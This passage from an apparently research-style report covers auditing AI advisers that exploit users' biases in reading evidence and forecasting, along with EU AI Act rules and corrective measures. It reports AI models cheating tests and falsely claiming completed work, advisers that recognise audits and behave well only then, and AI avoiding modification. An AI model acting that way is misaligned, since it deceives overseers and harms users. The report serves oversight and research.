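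The other reason is correlated evidence. Suppose reviewers think there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%, but if they all rest on the same assumption and amount to a single result, it falls only to 33%. Reviewers who mistakenly treated the papers as independent would therefore be far too confident that the system is not scheming, even if every paper were accurate.

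This is the correlation neglect that Enke and Zimmermann measured, but here it could do far more damage. They found it mainly in complicated tasks, and research by AI agents would probably be complicated in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agents may share training data and the same underlying model, that they could produce far more papers than people can read closely, and that some of the overlaps would be unknown.

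Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and say that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' own evaluations of misreporting. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and note that researchers have barely examined the human judgements on which training depends.

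### Which bias the evidence is about

Researchers do not seem to have varied or measured interpretation bias and forecast bias separately in people taking advice from an AI system. Cheng and colleagues varied the updating rule, but only in simulated readers, and did not measure what those readers expected to believe. Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after a conversation but did not ask how much they expected it to change their opinions. Participants in the basic income study were asked whether they wanted to keep using the chatbot, a decision that depends on a forecast, but were not asked for the forecast itself.

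Almost all the evidence on AI persuasion concerns what people believe or do after receiving advice. Most of these studies can't separate a biased reading of the advice from a reasonable response to new information. A study that could separate the two could use existing AI systems, but it would need questions with known answers, and it would have to ask people before the conversation what they expected to believe afterwards.

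## Auditing an AI adviser for each kind of exploitation

Researchers have most of the tools for testing whether an AI adviser exploits people's mistakes, but nobody seems to have run the whole test. The table lists the steps and how far researchers have tried each one. The untried steps are proposals that follow from the theory.

| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose questions whose correct answers the auditor knows | Yes, in experiments on belief updating |
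| 2. Create users who have the same facts and differ only in their updating rule | Yes, with simulated readers |
| 3. Check whether the adviser's evidence, order or explanations change with the rule | No |
| 4. Compare each user's payoff with what an adviser blind to her bias would have given her | Only in calculations |
| 5. Ask users what they expect to learn before they commit, and compare this with what they learn | Partly, with people learning about their own effort |
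| 6. Check whether offers change with the gap between the two | No |

### Exploitation or helpful tailoring

An adviser that notices how someone reads evidence might use this to help her, so finding that it adapts to her does not show that it exploits her. The auditor should compare her final belief with what the full evidence supports, and her payoff with what she would have got with an adviser that didn't know her bias.

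The belief comparison measures two gaps. The gap between the shopper's belief and what the adviser's messages justify comes from her misreading them. The gap between what the messages justify and what all the adviser's evidence justifies comes from what the adviser withheld. Even a shopper who makes no mistakes can have the second gap.

An auditor can't tell from a person's beliefs alone whether the adviser hurt her by adapting to her bias. In the earlier example, a recommendation left the overreactor overconfident in a product by 12 points and the underreactor underconfident by 14. Adapting helped the underreactor, even though her belief was slightly further off, while the overreactor lost an average of $6.51 per product considered, when she would have broken even with a blind adviser.

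The auditor has to construct the blind adviser, for example by turning off the system's memory and removing anything from the conversation that shows how the user reacts to evidence. Giving the adviser a different user's history would understate the harm, although it would look more natural. If half of all users overreact and half are unbiased, an adviser given a random user's history would still use the exploitative policy on an overreactor half of the time, and her measured loss would be $3.26 instead of $6.51.

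### Varying only the updating rule

To test for exploitation of interpretation bias, the auditor could invent two users who want the same gadget, have the same budget and start out 25% sure that it is good. The adviser can respond to how each user interprets evidence only if the user reveals it, so each first comments on a single good review of another product. One says that the review has settled the matter, and the other says that it has barely changed her mind. Everything else about them should match, including how wealthy they seem, because Wu and colleagues found that models recommended expensive flights more often to people who seemed well off.

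The adviser gets the same file of facts for both users. The auditor records which facts the adviser passes on to each user, in what order, and how it explains them. Reordering the evidence doesn't affect a geometric updater, so a test of order needs users with base-rate neglect or confirmation bias. To test explanations, the auditor can show both users identical evidence, have the adviser interpret it for each of them, and measure how far each explanation shifts the beliefs of a new group of readers.

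A good adviser might also treat the two users differently, for instance by warning the overreactor that one review is weak evidence. The auditor therefore needs to check whether the difference helps or harms the user. In the model, an adviser that earns commission recommends more bad products to an overreactor, while an adviser whose only objective is the shopper's welfare never recommends bad products.

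In the closest existing experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave simulated courts different updating rules. To see how the court would respond to the order of evidence, they fixed the evidence in each trial and varied only its order, starting with either the items most favourable to the prosecution or those most favourable to the defence. An audit would instead let the adviser choose the order and check whether its choice depended on the court's updating rule.

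### How many conversations the test needs

In the model, the adviser recommends 41.7% of products to an unbiased shopper and 52.5% to the overreactor. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the adviser treats both alike, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard formula for the number of conversations in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

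The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.417 and p₂ = 0.525, n is about 330, assuming one product per conversation.

Two changes to the design greatly reduce the number of conversations the test needs. The first is to use only products known to be bad, because the adviser recommends every good product to everyone. The rates to compare are then 22.2% and 36.7%, and about 150 conversations per group are enough. The second is to compare overreactors with underreactors, who get recommendations for 11.7% of bad products. This reduces the number to about 42 per group.

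Other considerations push the number up:

- **Weaker adaptation.** A real system may adapt less than the ideal adviser in the model. If the difference across all products were half as large, the auditor would need about 1,300 conversations per group instead of 330.
- **Several tests.** Testing evidence, order and explanation separately gives three chances of a false alarm. Keeping the overall risk at 5% raises 330 to about 440.
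- **Noisy payoffs.** Each purchase gains the shopper 40 dollars or loses her 60, so detecting the overreactor's average loss of 6.51 dollars from purchases alone takes about 435 products per group.

Finding no difference doesn't rule out exploitation either. If 330 conversations per group produced identical recommendation rates, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 7.5 percentage points in each direction. The adviser could still be adapting at more than half the strength the model predicts.

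### Recording what users expect to learn

An audit for exploitation of forecast bias has to start before the user subscribes, buys a report or hands over a decision. The auditor should ask the user, outside the chat, the forecasting questions described earlier, so that the adviser learns her expectations only from what she tells it. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment on effort is the nearest precedent, but it had no adviser.

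The last step is to check whether offers change with the user's error. A seller can innocently charge more to a user who expects a lot from a service, because it may really be worth more to her. To distinguish this from exploitation, the auditor can vary both what users expect and how informative the service actually is.

The lending model predicts the result. Suppose a borrower reads every signal correctly and ends up 70%, 50% or 30% sure that her project is good, with 50% meaning that the signal was empty. The auditor varies how often signals are empty and how often she says she expects them to be. The lender's best terms are:

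| | 10% of signals are empty | 80% of signals are empty |
|---|---|---|
| She expects 10% | Rate 0%, fee 0.286 | Rate −5.1%, fee 0.302 |
| She expects 80% | Rate 5.1%, fee 0.245 | Rate 0%, fee 0.258 |

When her forecast is right, the fee reflects the value of the service and the rate stays at zero. The rate changes only when her forecast is wrong. A seller that responded only to her enthusiasm would charge a higher fee when she expected more, but would not change the rate.

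### When the fee and the rate mislead

An auditor who can see prices but not beliefs can also use a shortcut based on the model. If only the fee differs from what unbiased customers pay, the lender is probably exploiting an interpretation bias. If the fee and the rate both differ, he is probably exploiting a forecast bias. This shortcut can fail in several ways.

The two biases can cancel out in the rate. In Bohren and Hauser's formula, the rate depends on the difference between the average squared belief that will arise and the average the borrower expects. Reading signals too optimistically raises the actual average, and expecting overly decisive signals raises the expected one. Suppose half of all signals are empty, and a borrower ends up 90%, 60% or 10% sure when she should be 70%, 50% or 30% sure. If she expects only a sixth of signals to be empty, and slightly more low signals than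 high ones, the two averages are equal and the lender's best rate is zero. He charges her a fee of 0.385, compared with 0.270 for an unbiased borrower, and she loses 0.140 on average. An auditor who saw that only the fee had changed would conclude that her forecast was accurate.

The shortcut also fails in two of the lending cases discussed earlier. A lender can exploit a forecast almost entirely through the fee, and a high rate with a low fee can be a response to either bias. Unusual terms are therefore a good reason to ask customers for their forecasts, but an auditor can't identify the bias from the terms alone.

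### Simulated users, paid participants and usage logs

Simulated users are cheap to run, and the auditor can choose their updating rules. But Cheng and colleagues found that large language models update roughly like Bayesians by default, so a simulated user without special instructions may not make the mistakes the audit is meant to test. Training small models to follow an assigned rule reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5% on versions of the rules that were not used in training. An auditor should check every simulated user on problems with known answers before relying on it.

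The adviser may also behave differently with simulated users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), found more manipulative language in conversations with synthetic participants than in those with real ones.

Paid participants have real biases, but those who overreact to evidence may also differ from others in age, education or wealth, and the adviser might be responding to those differences. The auditor can deal with this by randomly deciding, for each participant, whether the adviser can see her history. The auditor can then directly compare the payoffs of overreactors whose history the adviser could see with those of overreactors who got a blind adviser. The main limitation is that the stakes have to be small, since an auditor can't ethically cause people serious losses.

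Usage logs record real decisions with real stakes over months, but they rarely record what people believed or expected to believe, and often nobody knows the right answer. They are also the worst option for privacy. An auditor who estimates each customer's bias creates a list of who misreads evidence and how, which an exploitative adviser could use. The auditor can reduce this danger by keeping the estimates from the company and deleting them once the group results are ready.

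A reasonable plan is to screen an adviser with simulated users, confirm any suspicious result with human participants, and use logs to check whether the adviser behaves the same way outside the test.

### Test recognition and slow harm

An adviser might recognise the audit and behave well until it is over. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list this as an example of a deceptive technique. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a related problem in its research agenda: an AI aware of being trained may be motivated to avoid being modified. If an adviser recognised half of the test conversations and behaved well in those, the measured difference would be half its true size, and the auditor would again need about 1,300 conversations per group. If it recognised all of them, no sample would be large enough. Test users who resemble ordinary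 customers would help, as would comparing the adviser's behaviour in the audit with that in the logs.

An audit can also end too early. Pan and colleagues' learning method needed about 55 products to determine one shopper's cutoff. A test with one conversation per user would end before an adviser using this method had learned much about anyone. Some test accounts should therefore run for dozens of decisions, and the auditor should compare the early and later advice.

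Long tests also matter because the harm from each decision can be small. A shopper who loses 6.51 dollars per product considered is unlikely to notice the loss after one purchase, but she would lose about 650 dollars over a hundred products.

### What published evaluations could detect

Laboratories and public institutes have begun to test AI systems for manipulation, though with different aims. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with the model or read information cards, both of which favoured one side, and rated it again. The researchers gave the model the same kind of hidden goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or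 invent misinformation. Participants then chose whether to act on their views, for example by investing a small bonus.

In the policy studies, a second language model searched the tested model's replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate people and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two conditions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Effects were largest in finance and smallest in health, so passing an audit on one topic is weak evidence that a model would pass on others.

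This evaluation could detect an adviser that pressures people or changes their minds. It couldn't isolate an interpretation bias, because it didn't compare participants' final beliefs with what the evidence warranted. An adviser that politely showed someone only two genuine, favourable reviews out of ten might use none of the eight tactics. The evaluation also couldn't detect forecast bias, because it didn't ask participants what they expected to believe after the conversation. False promises, one of the tactics, could raise a person's expectations, but counting the promises doesn't measure those expectations.

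The investment task would be fairly easy to adapt. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, so they could also set the true chance that one outperforms the other and calculate the correct belief. They could ask participants for forecasts before the chat. Participants could already choose to see a professional financial adviser afterwards, and asking what they expected to learn from one would also test for forecast bias.

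Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, have the same two gaps.

Other evaluations don't involve people. Akbulut and colleagues describe several, including DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and tactics to keep users engaged, and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. These tests can show what a model is willing to do, but neither bias can appear without a person or simulated user who has it. Cheng and colleagues' simulated courts could show whether an adviser responds to an interpretation bias, if the adviser could observe the court's reactions before choosing its evidence.

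### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Two bans in the European Union's AI Act are relevant to this kind of exploitation and have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union added other bans in July 2026 but left these two unchanged.

Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. It bans an AI system when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
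2. These techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has similar requirements for distorted behaviour and significant harm.

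Ordinary errors of judgement don't count as vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b). The European Commission explains in its guidelines that the vulnerability must result from belonging to one of the listed groups. An adult who overreacts to reviews is not protected for that reason alone. But an adviser that exploited an older person's reduced cognitive capacity could break the rule.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act can cover AI systems that exploit ordinary errors in reasoning. According to the Commission's guidelines, manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, among other weaknesses. The manipulation doesn't have to be intended, and the Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate from human feedback. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average person, but they can consider a specific individual if the manipulation is highly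 personalised. The guidelines also cite a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. This suggests that showing someone only selected true evidence could count as manipulation.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many everyday cases. An average loss of $6.51 on a gadget would probably not qualify, but losing a large part of a pension might. Small losses spread across millions of users are harder to classify, because regulators can consider cumulative effects and the number of people affected. The ban also excludes lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its objectives, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves.

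Exploiting a forecast bias is harder to fit under the ban. The lender in the model sets a price that takes advantage of the borrower's mistaken expectations, but he doesn't create those expectations or mislead her about the contract, so his pricing may not count as a manipulative or deceptive technique. The case would be stronger against an adviser that raised her expectations by showing her only its most impressive results.

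*Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case depends on its facts. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement rules were due to apply only from 2 August 2026. When the European Commission consulted member states for its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans and noted that there was little practical experience to judge it by.

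Auditors have to follow the Act too. It exempts scientific research on how people respond to manipulative AI, but the Commission says this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Testing an experimental adviser on real customers could therefore fall under the same rules as selling one.

Consumer law may reach more cases, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing that directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The Act would keep the directive's substance and add nearly twenty specific obligations for digital services, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It isn't law yet. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the Act would protect people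 from AI agents and personalised prices.

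## Choosing a correction for each bias

An audit can show that an adviser exploits someone's mistakes, but not which correction to use. A correction could change how the person reads evidence, what she expects to learn, or what the adviser is allowed to do. Recent trials with AI advice mostly test warnings and measure what people believe afterwards, so there is far more evidence on correcting interpretation bias than forecast bias.

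### Presenting the evidence differently

People misread some evidence because of its form. Natural frequencies express evidence as counts, as in "of 35 gadgets with favourable reviews, 20 are good". Likelihood ratios express it as a multiplier, as in "a favourable review multiplies the odds of a good gadget by four".

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared counts with likelihood ratios by asking 329 medical and psychology students for the chance that someone with a positive test has a virus. In the version with counts, 10 people in 1,000 have the virus, and the test is positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the other 990, so the answer is 8 out of 103. In the version with ratios, the odds start at 10 to 990 and a positive test multiplies them by eight, giving 80 to 990. With counts, 36.2%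 of students answered correctly, compared with 21.6% with ratios. For two positive tests in a row, students did better with ratios (10.6% correct, compared with 4.9% with counts) because they only had to multiply by eight again.

So counts suit a single piece of evidence and ratios suit a series, but about nine in ten students failed the two-test problem even in the better format. Giving people the answer would be safer, provided someone other than the adviser supplies the numbers. The students also thought the test was more accurate when they saw ratios, so a format meant to improve someone's reading of the evidence might also change her forecast.

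Telling people how accurate an AI is may help them judge its accuracy without much changing how they respond to its recommendations. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people estimate the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They told about half the participants that the AI was right 76% of the time, and how often it was right for each age group. These participants judged the AI's accuracy better, with an average error of 14.4 points for "over 21" recommendations, compared with 20.5 points for the others. But both groups changed their estimates in much the same way after a recommendation.

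Marking reports that repeat one another should reduce correlation neglect, but "count each source once" is too crude a rule. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which studies language models as readers, k reports are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones if their errors are normally distributed with the same variance and a correlation of ρ. Five reports with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.67, so counting all five overstates the evidence and counting the source once understates it. A label could state the equivalent number, but it seems no one has tested such a label with people.

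The right correction for correlation neglect also depends on how much people trust the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own even when the two overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that such people can sometimes do better by trusting the AI less than it deserves. For example, the shopper who counted one favourable review twice reached 84% instead of the correct 57%. If the second copy came from an AI and she gave it half its proper weight, she would reach only 73%. A campaign to build trust in the AI would return her to 84%.

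The obvious remedy for omissions is to show what the adviser left out. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines cherry-picking as presenting only the facts that support a narrative and omitting readily available contrary ones. The shopper who saw two favourable reviews out of ten reached 84% when she should have reached 35%. With a full tally, she could cancel each favourable review against a critical one, and a five-five split would leave her at 25%. This proposal is also untested. A note that eight reviews were missing would probably help less than the tally, since many of Enke's participants ignored missing information.

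### Warnings and training

A short warning can roughly halve an AI's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Some first read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. Their views shifted 48% less than those of people who had not read the warning, who moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

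The warning made people change their beliefs less, which would help those who overreact to evidence but make underreaction worse. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether it also weakens honest persuasion, such as a chatbot talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

Warnings during the conversation can be more specific. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. For about half of them, the interface labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and named the hidden incentive. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of the other participants.

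That figure is probably the best case, because the labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. An outside monitor would have only the text. Smith and colleagues tried a classifier that read the text alone, and it barely agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with one another.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a separate classifier in a trial with 150 people. Warnings at the moment of steering reduced how often people followed steered recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Requiring a written response to each warning added no detectable benefit, and a briefing beforehand had no significant effect. Each group had only about 30 people, so the briefing result is only weak evidence against Orchinik and Rand. In every group, the typical participant flagged none of the manipulative replies, so people may resist steering without being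 able to identify it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also review research on inoculation, which exposes people to manipulative tactics in advance. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments found that it helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five studies of emotional manipulation, however, inoculation helped people spot the tactic, but it improved their judgment of what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

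Training people in Bayes' rule has a weak record. According to *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, no single intervention has proved consistently effective across tasks, formats and populations.

### Second opinions

A second opinion helps if it brings new evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, with advice from one or more AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People did better with a small panel of AIs than with a single one, but panels of five were no better than panels of three. When the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

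Agreement between AIs is weaker evidence than it looks if they share training data or methods. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers that are each right 70% of the time. With 14 independent advisers, the chance that all are wrong is about one in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between advisers, it rises to about one in 2,000, and with 0.5 to about one in 67. A second adviser is therefore more useful to the shopper if it draws on different evidence and has no stake in the sale. Advisers with opposing stakes can cancel each other out and leave her believing what she did before.

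### Letting people see before they commit

Free trials, cooling-off periods and consent in stages could reduce the harm from a forecast bias, because each lets a person find out what she will learn before she commits. No trials seem to have tested these protections with AI advisers. The results below are calculated from the earlier models.

A trial period could help the shopper who expects only 10% of signals to be empty when half of them are. She thinks there is an 8% chance that two or more of her first five signals will be empty. The true chance is 81%, so five free reports would probably surprise her. But this works only if the adviser can't pick its most decisive reports for the trial.

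A cooling-off right would help the borrower who expected sharper information than she got and lost 0.044 on average. If she could cancel after seeing the signal and get her fee back, with the loan terms unchanged, she would keep the loan only if she were at least 61% sure that her project was good, and she would gain 0.118 on average. The lender would then change his terms to the ones that are best for him under the new rule, which are a 27% interest rate and a fee of 0.306, whatever she had expected to learn. She would still gain 0.084 on average.

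The new terms protect the borrower, but they also put her off some worthwhile loans, so she and the lender together make 0.242, compared with 0.332 before. A cooling-off period doesn't help her forecast if it ends before the first analysis arrives, so it should start when she sees the analysis. The right to cancel also doesn't correct misreading, because a borrower who overreacts to evidence would keep loans she ought to cancel.

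The shopper accepted a dollar to let an AI agent order for her because she wrongly expected the test report to be inconclusive. With consent in stages, the agent would have had to show her the report before asking to take over the decision. She would have seen that the report settled the matter and decided for herself.

The nearest experimental evidence is on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an AI that had been always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right AI later persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong AI 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong AI 48%. People trusted the AI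 at first, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of its errors.

A forecast record would extend this idea. Before each report, the service would ask the user how sure she expects to be afterwards, and later show her those forecasts alongside the beliefs she reached. Nobody seems to have tried this. It couldn't expose a misreading in a user whose forecasts already match her later beliefs. Such a user would need to see how the products turned out.

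### Why correcting one bias can backfire

Bohren and Hauser give an example of why correcting one bias without considering the other is risky. A firm can adopt one of two new technologies, each equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0. Testing a technology costs 0.1. As in the earlier example of the engineer, results centre on +1 or −1 with a variance of 1, and the firm misjudges the variance. After testing the first technology, the firm either adopts it or pays to test the second and adopts whichever did better.

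The firm's forecast determines how sure it must be of the first technology before it stops, and its reading of the result determines how good that result must be to make it that sure. An unbiased firm stops when it is 65% sure, which takes a result of 0.32.

Now suppose the firm thinks the variance is only 0.25. It expects the second test to be very informative, so it holds out until it is 78% sure. But it also overreacts, so a first result of just 0.16 is enough, and it stops too soon. If someone corrects only its reading, it still holds out for 78%, which now takes a result of 0.64, and it tests too much. The table works out how often the firm tests the second technology, for three sizes of error:

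| What the firm gets right | Thinks the variance is 0.25 | Thinks it is 2 | Thinks it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 56% | 39% |
| Its reading only | 65% | 53% | 48% |
| The forecast of its own biased beliefs | 54% | 54% | 25% |
| The forecast an unbiased firm would make | 52% | 65% | 91% |
| Both | 58% | 58% | 58% |

If the firm in the first column is told that it overreacts, so that it forecasts its own beliefs accurately, almost nothing changes. Correcting only how it reads evidence more than triples its average loss from testing the wrong amount, from 0.0006 to 0.0021. Both losses are tiny, so the example matters because it shows that this correction can increase the loss, not because of the size of the increase.

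If the firm thinks the tests are noisier than they are, the effect of correcting its reading of the results depends on how much it overestimates the noise. If it believes the variance is 2, its underreaction partly makes up for its low expectations of the second test, so correcting its reading does harm. If it believes the variance is 6, the underreaction adds to the problem and correcting it helps. With these numbers, correction starts to help at a believed variance of about 3.6. Giving this firm an unbiased forecast while it still misreads results makes it test far too often, because it expects the second test to be decisive and doesn't foresee how little the first will change its beliefs.

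This suggests measuring both biases before correcting either, then looking for a shared cause. Here both come from one wrong belief about noise, so a firm that fully took the true variance into account would lose both biases. But people may not fully take such a fact into account. Kovach and colleagues' participants learned how accurate the AI was and went on updating as before, which could leave them in a position like the one in the table's fourth row. So the next step is to test each correction alone and both together, and compare the resulting decisions. A correction that improves beliefs on a test but worsens decisions shouldn't be used by itself.

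### Restricting the adviser instead

Rules for the adviser don't depend on people learning anything. AISI asks in its research agenda whether limiting the form of a message could get more information out of an AI we know is trying to deceive us.

In the shopping model, fixing what a message means helps shoppers. Limiting the vocabulary alone does not, because the adviser's best policy already uses just two messages, "buy" and "don't buy". If a regulator required at least 80% of recommended products to be good, and could check, the adviser would sell 31.3% of products instead of 41.7%, and an unbiased shopper would gain $6.25 on average instead of nothing.

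Limits on the form of the adviser's messages are more effective against tactics that need extra messages. Someone who counts five copies of a recommendation as five separate reports loses $23.31 on average. She breaks even if the adviser may send only one message per product and she has no other bias. A ban on explanations would stop the adviser from supplying a misleading one.

Removing conversation also means losing its benefits. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which conversation helped people rely on AI more appropriately than static explanations did, and research in which it made them rely too much on wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found that bare hints were much less persuasive than conversations. But true hints were no more persuasive than false ones, whereas in conversation the truth had some advantage among people who were already confident.

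Another option is to require the same evidence for everyone. Suppose a third of shoppers overreact, a third are unbiased and a third underreact, with the same strengths of bias as in the earlier table. If the adviser can tailor its policy to each group, overreactors lose $6.51 on average, unbiased shoppers break even and underreactors gain $4.75. If it must use one policy, it earns most by persuading even the underreactors, and all three groups gain $4.75. But if fewer than about 19% of shoppers underreact, the adviser earns more by not trying to persuade them, so they buy nothing and miss the $4.75 they would have gained under tailoring.

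A ban on tailoring would also miss a lot of manipulation. The chatbot in Smith and colleagues' trial shifted people's beliefs without being personalised. And the ban would stop an honest adviser from warning an overreactor that one review is weak evidence, or from giving counts to one person and ratios to another.

A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. It would require an adviser to give everyone who asks the same question the same facts and offers, but would let explanations vary if the adviser keeps a record of them. An auditor could use the tests described earlier to check compliance. The rule still leaves room for slanted explanations, so it suits advisers with a modest stake in the outcome better than those paid by commission. It is also untested.

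### When Bayes' rule is the wrong target

Most of these corrections try to bring people closer to Bayes' rule. That is the right aim if they understand the evidence correctly, but Bervoets and colleagues show that it can be wrong otherwise.

Their example translates easily to shopping. A good product gets favourable reviews two thirds of the time. A cynical shopper thinks companies plant praise for bad products, so she believes that good products get favourable reviews 10% of the time and bad ones 90%. If she reads enough reviews of a good product and applies Bayes' rule, she becomes certain that it is bad. She does better if she moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer after each review, and by less and less as reviews accumulate. She then ends up putting the probability that the product is good at 7/24, or 29%, which is still a poor estimate.

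Bayes' rule does better than the cautious rule if her beliefs about reviews are roughly right. Suppose she thinks good products get favourable reviews 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. Bayes' rule then leads her to the truth, while the cautious rule leaves her at 17/24, or 71%. In general, this kind of caution brings her closer to the truth exactly when Bayes' rule would not lead her to it.

Some departures from Bayes' rule don't offer this protection. Bervoets and colleagues find that geometric underreaction eventually leads to the same certainty as Bayes' rule, whether the belief is right or wrong, and that overreaction can make beliefs swing without settling.

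Teaching someone to update correctly can hurt her if she is still wrong about her AI adviser. The shopper in the earlier example thinks the adviser recommends a tenth of bad products, but it secretly recommends half. If she applies Bayes' rule to that belief, she becomes 77% confident that the product is good, buys it and loses $12.50 on average. If she gives the recommendation only 60% of its apparent weight, she reaches 56% and doesn't buy, so training her out of this underreaction would cost her money. She first needs an accurate record of how the adviser's recommendations turned out, and a trainer should judge success by her decisions rather than by how closely she follows the formula.
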